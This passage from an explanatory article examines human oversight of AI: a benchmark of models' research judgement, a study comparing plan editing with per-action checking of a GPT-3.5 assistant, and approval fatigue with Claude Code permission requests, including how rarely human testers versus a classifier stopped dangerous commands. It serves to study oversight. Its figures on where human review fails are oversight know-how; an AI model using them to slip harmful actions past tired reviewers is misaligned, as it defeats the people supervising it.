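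Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limiting how often a proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77 per cent of the time. A second calculation gives 83 per cent, but it covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

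The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length and 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance and the other models were not measurably better.

Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It scored 60 per cent overall, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

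Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance on this task. The lowest score of any model was about 41 per cent. A score well below chance would mean that a model consistently prefers what the researchers dislike, but with so few pairs, 41 per cent could still be bad luck.

The 77 per cent figure overstates how reliable researchers usually are, because the benchmark contains only pairs on which one of them was confident and saw a large difference. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the figure measures only agreement between researchers, who can agree on a proposal that later fails.

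Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21 per cent, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the text. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but people may have to run the experiment to settle a disagreement about what will work.

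The researchers also had little time, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for each batch of 15 proposals. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter had the same doubt about the models, which reasoned briefly and could not search the web.

### Editing a plan or checking each action

An assistant's plan for an everyday task should be easier to judge than a research proposal, since most people know what a correctly set alarm looks like. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six such tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

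The participants were in four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan, one could check each action before it ran, one could do both, and one could do neither. People who checked actions could approve them, ask for a change or choose a different action themselves. Three of the six tasks came with correct plans and three with flawed ones.

| Share of correct results | Neither | Check actions | Edit plan | Both |
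|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Arrange a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but these three tasks show that the two kinds of involvement catch different errors. The currency task required two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. Since the assistant could take only one action per step, it left one exchange out. People who checked the actions couldn't add the missing step, while those who could edit the plan could split the step in two, though few noticed that they needed to.

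The trip plan was correct, so approving it was the right decision. The assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people checking its actions could correct this, and most of them missed it. In the alarm task, editing did harm because some participants introduced errors into a correct plan.

After reading each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. Of those who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each of the three flawed ones. Being able to edit plans didn't make people's trust more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the flawed plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant thought the plans looked nice and saw no room for improvement.

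This trust was not always misplaced. The study counted any plan with a fault as one that people should distrust, yet the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result 78 per cent of the time when the assistant worked alone. The currency plan is a better example of misplaced trust, because it never worked without editing, yet at least 80 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

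Even when the plan was flawless, the assistant failed about a third of the time. Nearly all these failures happened because the assistant got a detail of an action wrong or produced no valid action. Current models would make far fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5, but approving a plan still leaves open any details the plan doesn't mention.

Participants who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident about the plans. Checking the actions also took more effort and lowered people's confidence in the results.

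### Permission requests and approval fatigue

Many coding agents already ask for approval of single actions. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked the user before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent has to obey the user's answer, whether or not anyone later uses that answer for training.

The drawback of approving single actions is the number of requests, which Anthropic says leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article about AI security, cites an earlier Anthropic figure that people approved 93 per cent of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent and suggested that reviewing had become a habit. It also acknowledged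 that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

One would expect a high acceptance rate if most requests deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and refuses exactly the bad ones | 970 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 at random | 970 | About 29 |

Both reviewers approve 97 per cent of requests, although one is perfect and the other pays no attention. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. So to find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to know which requests they should have refused.

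The technology blog Hyrax reported figures from an Anthropic test of how often human testers and an automatic classifier stopped dangerous commands. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The decline is the best evidence of fatigue, because a low rate from the start could just mean that the testers didn't recognise the commands as dangerous. Testers may also be less careful than people who are protecting their own files. Anthropic had a reason to welcome the result, because it was arguing for auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this as a setting in which Claude decides about permissions for the user while safeguards monitor its actions before they run.

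Approving every step gives the user several chances to stop a harmful course of action, but at these rates that adds only limited protection. If the harm requires three dangerous commands and the user has an independent 13.6 per cent chance of stopping each, they will stop at least one about 35 per cent of the time. If the chance of stopping each command is 5 per cent, that falls to 14 per cent.

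Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. That may be true, but a rejection rate is as hard to interpret as an acceptance rate. A plan contains more to object to than a single command, and users may reject a sound plan because they want something different. In the study with the everyday assistant, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, yet few repaired the plan for exchanging currency, and some made correct plans worse. A fairer comparison would put the same dangerous command in a plan and in a permission request, and measure how often users notice it in each.
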